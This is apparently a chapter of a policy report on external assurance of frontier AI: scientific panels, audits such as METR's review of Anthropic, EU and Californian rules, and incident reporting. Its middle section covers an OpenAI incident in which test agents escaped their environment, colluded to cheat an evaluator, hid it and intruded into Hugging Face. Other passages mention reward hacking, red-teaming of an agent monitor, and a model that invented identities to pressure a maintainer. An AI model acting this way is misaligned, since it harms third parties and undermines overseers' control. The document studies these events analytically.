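By late 2025 several leading developers referred to safety cases in their frameworks, but Bengio and colleagues describe adoption as limited and inconsistent. They cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented protections worked in practice. Anthropic's Risk Reports are among the closest published equivalents in 2026, because Anthropic uses them to argue that the remaining danger is acceptable, and outside reviewers such as METR have challenged parts of its reasoning. Neither American nor EU law requires a regulator to accept a developer's argument before the developer releases a model.

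## What international scientific panels can assess

A safety case covers one system, and the company that built the system usually writes it. Governments also need to know whether the combined evidence from all developers, testers and academics shows that safety practices work. Scientific assessments are meant to answer such questions. A group of experts reviews the existing research, judges how strongly it supports each possible answer, and reports where specialists agree and disagree. The experts run no new tests and leave policy choices to governments.

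For frontier AI, the two main international assessments are the Safety Report and the reports of the UN panel.

### How an assessment weighs evidence

Assessors do more than count studies. Suppose three studies have asked whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task (all figures invented). Two small ones, with 40 participants each, found that it raised the success rate by 0 and 5 percentage points. A larger one, with 400 participants, found a rise of 20 points. Most of the studies therefore found little or no effect. But weighting each result by its number of participants gives an average rise of

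(40 × 0 + 40 × 5 + 400 × 20) / 480 ≈ 17 points

Even that average could mislead if the larger study used a newer model, because it would describe neither the old model nor the new one. If a developer ran the larger study on its own product, assessors should look for another team that has repeated it. Ten papers that reuse one developer's data are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Assessors should explain these judgments so that readers can see where they might disagree.

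Assessors also need terms that every reader understands in the same way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. It separately rates its confidence in each finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. AI assessors often have no probability to report for an unprecedented catastrophe, but they could still rate their confidence in each step that might lead to it. On present evidence, they would have high confidence that AI systems can discover serious software flaws and low confidence that these systems could permanently escape human control.

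Assessors may report that removing hazardous text before training protects a model better than unlearning does, but they may not tell governments to require it. Their choice of topics and words can still influence policy. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the UN panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". The definition draws on earlier ones from the OECD and the EU, and Salvaggio argues that successive versions since 2019 have obscured the role of the people who design and build AI. He acknowledges that one passage of the same report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The definition may do little damage in law, since legislators who want to impose duties will have to name the responsible companies anyway, but it could have more effect on how officials describe an accident.

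### Faster than climate science, with less review

More than 100 experts contribute to the Safety Report, and countries nominate advisers who comment on drafts. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies also comment, but the writers have the final say.

The UN panel has a broader scope, which includes AI's opportunities and social impacts, and a more formal selection process. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, an open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates and that the 40 members will serve for three years. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The selectors considered geography, gender and governments' nominations as well as expertise.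 This makes the panel more representative than a group chosen for expertise alone, though perhaps less specialised in frontier safety.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the panel with the IPCC and with IPBES, which does similar work on biodiversity. Its author, Tony Oweke, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. In both older bodies, governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts judge the evidence and write the reports.

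| | Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI, mainly at the frontier | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change | Biodiversity and ecosystems |
| Who appoints the experts | The chair and writing team; countries nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Leaders whom governments choose | Leaders whom governments choose |
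| Who reviews drafts | Government nominees, companies and outside experts | Outside experts, informally; no detailed procedure published by July 2026 | Experts and governments | Experts and governments |
| Must governments approve the summary? | No | No | Yes, line by line | Yes |
| Time for a full assessment | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years | Three years |

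The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report 120 days later. A reporting cycle as long as the IPCC's would be too slow for AI. At the rate of progress the panel cites, the software tasks that agents can complete get three to eight times longer in one year and more than 1,000 times longer in six years. Even a yearly report can go out of date quickly. The Safety Report found that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous cyberattack, but this was out of date within about six months.

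Faster reports leave less time for review. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that long cycles allow extensive checking of drafts, and that the UN panel's thematic briefs, which are short reports on single issues, get less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports. The Safety Report similarly had two brief updates between its first and second editions. A quick brief followed by a slower full report is a reasonable compromise, as long as the full report corrects any errors in the brief.

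Readers also need to know how much the experts disagreed. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims "broad consensus" among its members, but says that none of them has to endorse every point. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) complains that this smooths over disagreements that the panel has a mandate to document. The paper quotes the disclaimer as saying that no member endorses every point, whereas the panel says only that no member has to. The complaint still has force, because readers can't tell whether 39 members or 25 supported a given sentence.

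Agreement between the Safety Report and the UN panel should also carry less weight than agreement between two unconnected groups. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, and both rely on much of the same research. If that research contains an error, both could repeat it.

### What the two bodies say about safety practices

Both bodies find that safety practices are spreading but that few people know how well they work. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence about the practices' long-term effect. One of the few firm numbers is their finding that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time. The UN panel adds that dozens of governance instruments already exist but rarely measure real-world effectiveness. It calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic".

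Developers have begun to restrict models that pass the developers' own danger thresholds, which the UN panel treats as a sign of how urgent independent assessment has become. The panel objects that developers set these thresholds without standard tests or outside verification, and it judges that assurance that a model is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill". This finding is about who holds the evidence and doesn't show that the models are unsafe. From outside, a company with excellent protections would look much the same as a company with poor ones.

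The panel believes that even the developers of closed models, who can do the most to limit misuse, cannot yet do enough. It sees some promise in methods that look inside a model. For example, researchers can train a small program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a program on a closed model only if the developer gives them much deeper access than usual. They also have to confirm that a model's written reasoning reflects what it is really doing.

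Monitoring after release could fill some of the gaps. Developers could publish anonymous, aggregate data on how people use their models, and users could report problems. The panel found no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each keep their own database of AI incidents, and without common categories, a rise in recorded incidents could mean more failures, more users or better reporting.

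The panel's members can notice that two studies conflict, or that only a developer has measured something, but they have no right to enter a laboratory and repeat the measurements. Some officials have overstated what the panel's work can support. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations press release that the realities in the preliminary report were now "independently verified".

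#### What the Singapore Consensus adds

Gaps in research limit what any assessor can evaluate. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) addresses this by setting out the research that AI safety most needs. One part covers control, including how to monitor and interrupt highly capable systems. Another covers societal resilience, including how to track AI use across the economy, respond to incidents, and build institutions for a world with many agents.

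A companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under "least privilege", an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Under others, people should be able to trace, audit and interrupt an agent's actions. Assessors could count how many companies follow each principle, which is easier than judging whether a company is "safe". Researchers would still have to test whether the principles work by comparing how often agents cause harm with and without them.

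### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The UN panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, applied these methods to a single event. Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on hacking tasks. Some of the agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate had worked together to cheat, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

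The known damage was limited. While Hugging Face was still investigating, Scientific American reported the company's statement that the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal data sets, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. The agents did not copy themselves to other computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls them an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", but notes that they kept running on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI could therefore stop them by shutting down computers it controlled, which would not work if a model had copied its weights to computers elsewhere.

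The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an outside investigation by METR and wider research. The brief appeared 26 days after OpenAI and METR published their main findings on 26 August. The panel issued it as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York.

#### What the panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping these agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones. It found that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide what it is doing. Training can produce such systems through "reward hacking", in which a model learns to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The panel also found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern.

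The panel sensibly refused to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. One incident could not support such an estimate, because nobody knows how many comparable tests ended without trouble or how much more dangerous the next models will be.

The panel made no recommendations either. Instead it reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt. One of its members, Qinghua Lu, named three in the press release, and each addresses a weakness that the incident exposed:

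- **Incident reporting.** If five developers each see two failures of the same kind in a year, none of them may recognise a pattern that would be obvious from all ten.
- **Independent scrutiny.** An outside reviewer has less reason than the developer to dismiss an early warning.
- **Layered safeguards.** One faulty barrier then does not lead straight to a breach.

Lu warned that these practices may not be enough. Unlike an aircraft, a capable agent might learn how its safety systems work and look for a way around them.

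*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked", but it goes further and claims that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The incident is poor evidence for the second claim. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and argues that the protections on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If OpenAI is right, the incident shows what can happen without those protections but reveals little about whether they are failing.

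#### Misalignment or corporate misconduct?

In October, Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel had misread the event, which they saw as a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent. They write that the system "didn't fail at all", because harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving the agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing few rules. They also question why the panel chose this case for its first brief, which they say makes agents look like a new class of risk that needs new technical answers.

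Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel's language. The panel states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, but it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that an agent's written messages are only plausible text given its training and input, so nobody should read motives into them.

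The published facts support parts of both readings.

| Stated fact | Read as corporate misconduct | Read as misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards | Strong support | Explains why the agents could act, but not why they tried |
| A team at OpenAI noticed odd behaviour in late May | Strong support, as the intrusion came in July | Little bearing |
| Some tasks had no safe way out | Support: the company designed the tasks | Support: bad incentives produced a bad strategy |
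| No human directed the individual steps | Compatible | Support |
| Agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it | Weak security alone does not explain it | Strong support |

Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own accounts. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, beginning in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" and the coverage of safeguards in internal tests. Switching off refusals is normal in such tests, but it makes the test environment the main protection, so a careful company would have strengthened and closely monitored it. An expert interviewed by Scientific American also thought better planning could have limited the breach, although he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up.

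Poor security doesn't explain why the agents looked for a way out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue, then concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI may have an interest in blaming its models, but because it trained them, this account does not clear the company of responsibility.

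The two sides agree more about the cause than their language suggests. OpenAI says it did not intend the intrusion, which makes this a case of misalignment even if carelessness caused it. When Tucker and colleagues write that the system did what OpenAI built it to do, they mean that it followed its incentives, and following badly designed incentives is the standard example of reward hacking. The two sides still disagree about who should answer for the result and what to fix first.

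A simple model helps with the second question. Suppose agents try a forbidden shortcut in 20% of test runs, and the test environment fails to stop 5% of those attempts (invented figures). The share of runs that end in a breach is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 10 runs in 1,000

Halving either number would halve the breaches, so better security and better training are equally useful at first. Now suppose the next model is better at finding gaps, and the environment fails to stop 25% of its attempts. Breaches rise to 50 in 1,000, although the model is no more inclined to break the rules. To get back to ten, the company must either rebuild its defences or train the model to attempt the shortcut in only 4% of runs. This is the best argument for the panel's emphasis on training, but it does not excuse OpenAI's weak defences in 2026, when stronger ones were available.

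The critics are right that the panel should avoid describing agents as willing or self-sacrificing, but their account of the agents' messages goes too far the other way. Investigators can compare what an agent wrote with what it did next, and a message that accurately predicts an attack is useful evidence whether or not the agent has a mind.

Tucker and colleagues also overstate how far the panel ignored the company's part, since the press release listed overlooked security first among the lessons. But the panel could not have judged OpenAI's conduct properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explains that METR agreed to answer a specific set of questions, not to search comprehensively for root causes. So neither the panel nor its critics can say with confidence who at OpenAI knew what, or why the warnings in May did not stop the tests.

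### The members' employers and the panel's funders

A panel that assesses companies needs some independence from them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI work mainly for large American technology firms. The panel's *Panel Members* lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank, and one of the two Chinese members founded Alibaba Cloud, though he has run a research laboratory since 2023. Several others have co-founded smaller AI companies.

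None of the listed posts is at OpenAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face, so no member was judging a current employer in the September brief. But Google competes directly with OpenAI, and a member from a rival could have an interest in making OpenAI look careless. The same member could equally want the panel to treat the incident as a general AI problem, to avoid stricter rules on internal testing everywhere. The direction of a bias is often hard to predict, which is a reason to disclose interests even when nobody suspects dishonesty.

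Excluding everyone from industry would deprive a panel of expertise. The UN panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so many of the people who know how developers build and test frontier models work for these companies. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and working groups that could each include up to three specialists with industry ties. These specialists would contribute their knowledge but would not vote on the panel's conclusions.

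The panel's funding raises a separate problem. The panel lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private body whose money comes from the technology industry. In July, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel had not published the amounts or conditions of this funding, or any declarations of individual members' interests, but they said this was not evidence of capture.

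The question became more pressing on 25 September, four days after the brief, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a Byline Times investigation, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. According to the newspaper, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. The significance of such ties depends on the donor's interests and the panel member's relationship with the donor. A donor who still owns shares in OpenAI has a direct stake in the panel's conclusions, while one who made a charitable grant years ago may have none. Similarly, a member who received a salary from a donor is in a different position from one who once attended a conference at the donor's expense.

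The UN's general safeguard is disclosure, and its FAQ states that members must declare all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. If those declarations stay inside the UN, outsiders cannot tell serious ties from trivial ones. Tucker and colleagues describe other scientific bodies that have gone further. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Publication would suit the UN panel best because a few companies dominate the field and many researchers have ties to them.

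The critics follow their own advice and disclose that Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. Their publisher discloses that it has received money from the Omidyar Network. Together, the two disclosures take up only a few lines.

Financial disclosure forms would not reveal panel members' intellectual commitments. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research of some of its most prominent members. They ask the panel to explain how it ranks its topics, which is a fair request and does not question anyone's integrity. The brief on OpenAI had an obvious justification, since the incident was recent and serious. The panel could state that justification, along with which other topics it considered and why they had to wait.

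### Reports that no government has approved

The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, a point that was contentious during the negotiations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution is vague and does not explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all member states decides such rules.

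Approval by governments takes a long time because any of them can object. Suppose that each of the UN's 193 members would accept a given sentence with a probability of 99%, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is

0.99^193 ≈ 14%

Negotiators would have had to rewrite most sentences, even though hardly anyone opposed them, and they couldn't have done that for a whole brief in 26 days. The governments of countries where the leading developers are based could also have blocked findings that embarrassed those companies. The IPCC's approval sessions have become more difficult as climate policy has become more divisive, and the largest powers are already rivals in AI.

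One great advantage of line-by-line approval is that a government finds it awkward to dismiss a text it has already accepted. No government has made that commitment to the UN panel's reports, and some distrusted the panel before it had written anything. The Inquirer reported that when the General Assembly appointed the members, an American representative said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" and that the administration was concerned about the "nontransparent way" of choosing the panel. Ukraine supported the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

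Giving governments the right to approve the text would probably not have won over the United States, which objected mainly to international authority, but it might have helped with developing countries that wanted a larger role. The panel could address the complaint about transparency without giving any government a veto by publishing how it chooses topics, how many members must agree before it reports a consensus, and how it answers reviewers' comments.

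The panel also needs some independence from the UN. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that UN agencies compete for money and mandates, and that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide the panel's secretariat on its own. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN bodies. The UN says the secretariat supports the panel and does not direct its scientific work. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation from the office because it has its own policy agenda. They also want donors to pay into a common fund so that no government's money supports a particular report.

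The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a way to combine speed with some official backing. Each working group would publish a preliminary draft as soon as its own experts approved it, and a council of governments would help review the reports before they became final. In an emergency, policymakers could use the draft immediately. The disadvantage is that journalists would report the draft and might ignore later corrections. But readers could compare the two published versions to see what changed after governments became involved.

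## How company safety practices can be checked from outside

A scientific panel has to rely on evidence that companies and testers release. There are four ways to check more closely whether a particular company keeps its safety promises, and they differ in what the checker can see and do.

| Check | What the checker sees | What the checker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company's own account of its practices | Publish and compare the accounts | The OECD's Hiroshima reports |
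| Rating | Published safety frameworks | Score and rank them | SaferAI's study of 12 frameworks |
| Inside review | Internal data and staff | Publish a judgment, on terms agreed with the company | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Legal supervision | Whatever the law allows it to demand | Order changes and impose fines | The EU's AI Office |

### Disclosure: the Hiroshima reports

The OECD runs the G7's reporting scheme, a public questionnaire in seven parts. In the first four, companies describe how they identify risks, how they manage them and protect their systems, what they publish about their models, and how they govern themselves and handle incidents. The other three cover labelling AI-generated content, research on safety, and work that benefits society.

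When the OECD launched the scheme in February 2025, 13 companies had promised to take part. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but seven were Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu, most of them far from the frontier of AI development. The scheme is therefore a better guide to how AI companies in rich countries describe their work than to the few models that could cause severe harm.

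The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports found that many companies attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and that mostly larger firms had developed tools for labelling AI content. Few companies described their methods in full, which makes their answers hard to compare. A company could truthfully write "Outside experts test our models before release" whether it hired one consultant for a day or gave a team three months, and OECD staff do not check which it did.

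Even so, a company that answers the same questions every year will find it harder to drop a practice quietly. Disclosure can also reveal facts that no outsider could have found. In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters, which readers learned of only because Anthropic eventually noticed it and chose to report it.

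### Rating: scores for written promises

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They based the criteria on established risk management principles from other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

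The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a good deal by learning from one another. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, named a capability at which it would pause development, or described a systematic search for risks that nobody had yet thought of.

A low score is good evidence that a document is vague, but a high score is weak evidence that a company is careful. Suppose one company promises 35% of the recommended practices and carries out half of them, while another promises 20% and carries out 95% (invented figures):

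0.35 × 0.50 = 17.5%

0.20 × 0.95 = 19%

The company with the much lower rating would do slightly more. Raters who see only the documents can't detect this, and a company could raise its score by improving the writing in its documents without changing its practices. Scores also go out of date. Two months after the study appeared, Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause.

Ratings are still useful because outsiders can hold a company only to promises it has written down. They work best alongside a check on whether the company keeps those promises, which requires access to the company's internal operations.

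### Inside review: METR at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR held around 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

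*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released, which was more access than METR had expected. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so its conclusions rest on Anthropic's records and on what staff said.

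#### What METR concluded

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

That range is wide because the measurements were uncertain. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, and scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

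METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Staff did not agree on the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

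#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

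METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know where material was removed, but they have to trust METR's judgment about the removed material.

A committee of the British House of Commons tried to see more of METR's report on Anthropic, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the company on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to supply the unredacted report in her reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

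Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing the report could worsen the race between developers if it explained how to speed up AI research. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell why the company removed each passage. It would help to show the full text to a second reviewer bound to secrecy, who could judge both METR's reasoning and the need for each cut.

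A review of this kind can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that none of the four companies made important redactions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Discussing this risk reveals less to competitors than describing in detail how a company trains its models.

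#### Where METR disagreed with the company

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic reported that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which Brinsa reports was less definite. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

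The difference mattered because a doubling is also Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. They disagreed about an early warning and about wording that made a borderline result look clear.

Outsiders can still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the line. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the published report that the company had already crossed it. Much depends on the comparison. If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 2 and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 without AI:

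2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

On METR's central figures, Anthropic had therefore doubled its historical rate but not the rate it would have had without AI, and its policy calls for both comparisons. If the new rate were 3, it would be more than double on both, since 3 / 1.4 ≈ 2.1. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, but it cited its expectations for future models, so the review's effect on that decision is unclear.

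In May, METR (2026) had also written that the evidence in Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support the report's conclusion, although other evidence persuaded METR that the conclusion was right. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake nobody could have found from the published summary alone.

Reviewers can also test a company's protections by attacking them. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which a METR staff member and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, tried to get round the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Reviewers can check such fixes from the inside only if the company lets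 them return.

### Supervision by law

A regulator doesn't need a company's invitation to check its safety practices. The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and the Act applies to these companies whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with severe harm.

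Under that chapter, a company:

- writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office a copy
- assesses every covered model for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation
- decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance
- sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release
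- has independent experts test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find qualified testers

The third step still lets the company choose how much risk to accept, but the law allows an official to read the company's reasoning and reject it. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

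The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the Office has had its full powers for only four months, and they do not yet apply to some older models. Companies' reports to the Office are largely confidential, so the public will find it hard to judge how strictly the Office reviews them.

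California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because a company that breaks a published commitment also breaks the law, ratings of written frameworks carry some weight that they would not have if the commitments were voluntary.

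| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the company's reports | The AI Office | The public; a state office gets summaries on internal use |
| Outside testing | Expected, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must say how far it took place |
| Power to test a model | Yes | Not under this law |
| Models used only inside the company | Coverage unclear | Risk summary about every three months |
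| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the Californian penalty for one violation. California's law is stronger on models that companies use internally, which may be the most dangerous ones. But the state's Attorney General can sue only after learning that a company has broken its promises, and the law provides no inspectors to check.

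### Reporting incidents and near misses

Incidents show where a company's protections failed to work as described in regular reports. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

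California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

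| | Report goes to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York, from January 2027 | The state | 72 hours |

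A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Only the last of California's four categories clearly includes near misses. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, and the model deceived a stranger instead of its developer, so the Californian definition does not seem to fit. The European one doesn't clearly fit either, because the attempt caused no serious harm. Other developers would still want to know about it, since their own agents might do the same.

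#### What aviation shows about confidentiality

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The American aviation regulator then set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. In 1976 it handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for a crime or an accident. The scheme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

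AI regulators could copy the practice of having one body learn from incident reports and another punish violations. Neither the EU nor California has fully done this, because in both places the reports go to a part of government. But California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its emergency office is due to publish yearly summaries without company names, starting in 2027.

Anonymity will be harder to provide than in aviation. An unnamed pilot could be any of thousands of people, but if a report describes an agent that escaped from a leading developer's test, readers could narrow the source to a handful of companies. The body that collects the reports might have to delay publication or leave out technical details, which would make the lessons less useful. It could instead share the details quickly with other developers under a duty of secrecy and publish them later.

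Aviation also limits confidentiality to events that did not end in disaster. After a crash, official investigators publish their findings and name the airline. The same division would suit AI. Companies that report near misses would be protected, and there would be a public inquiry when someone suffers serious harm.

Voluntary reports do not show how common a problem is, and a regulator that ranked companies by their number of reports would soon receive fewer.

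### Evaluators who depend on the company

Independence has at least three parts: who pays the evaluator, who lets it in, and who decides what it may publish.

| | METR at Anthropic | Auditor of a listed company's accounts | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free use of its models | The company | The public |
| Who grants access | Anthropic | The law | The law |
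| Who controls publication | METR writes the conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence | The auditor writes the opinion, which the company must publish | The Office, within rules on trade secrets |

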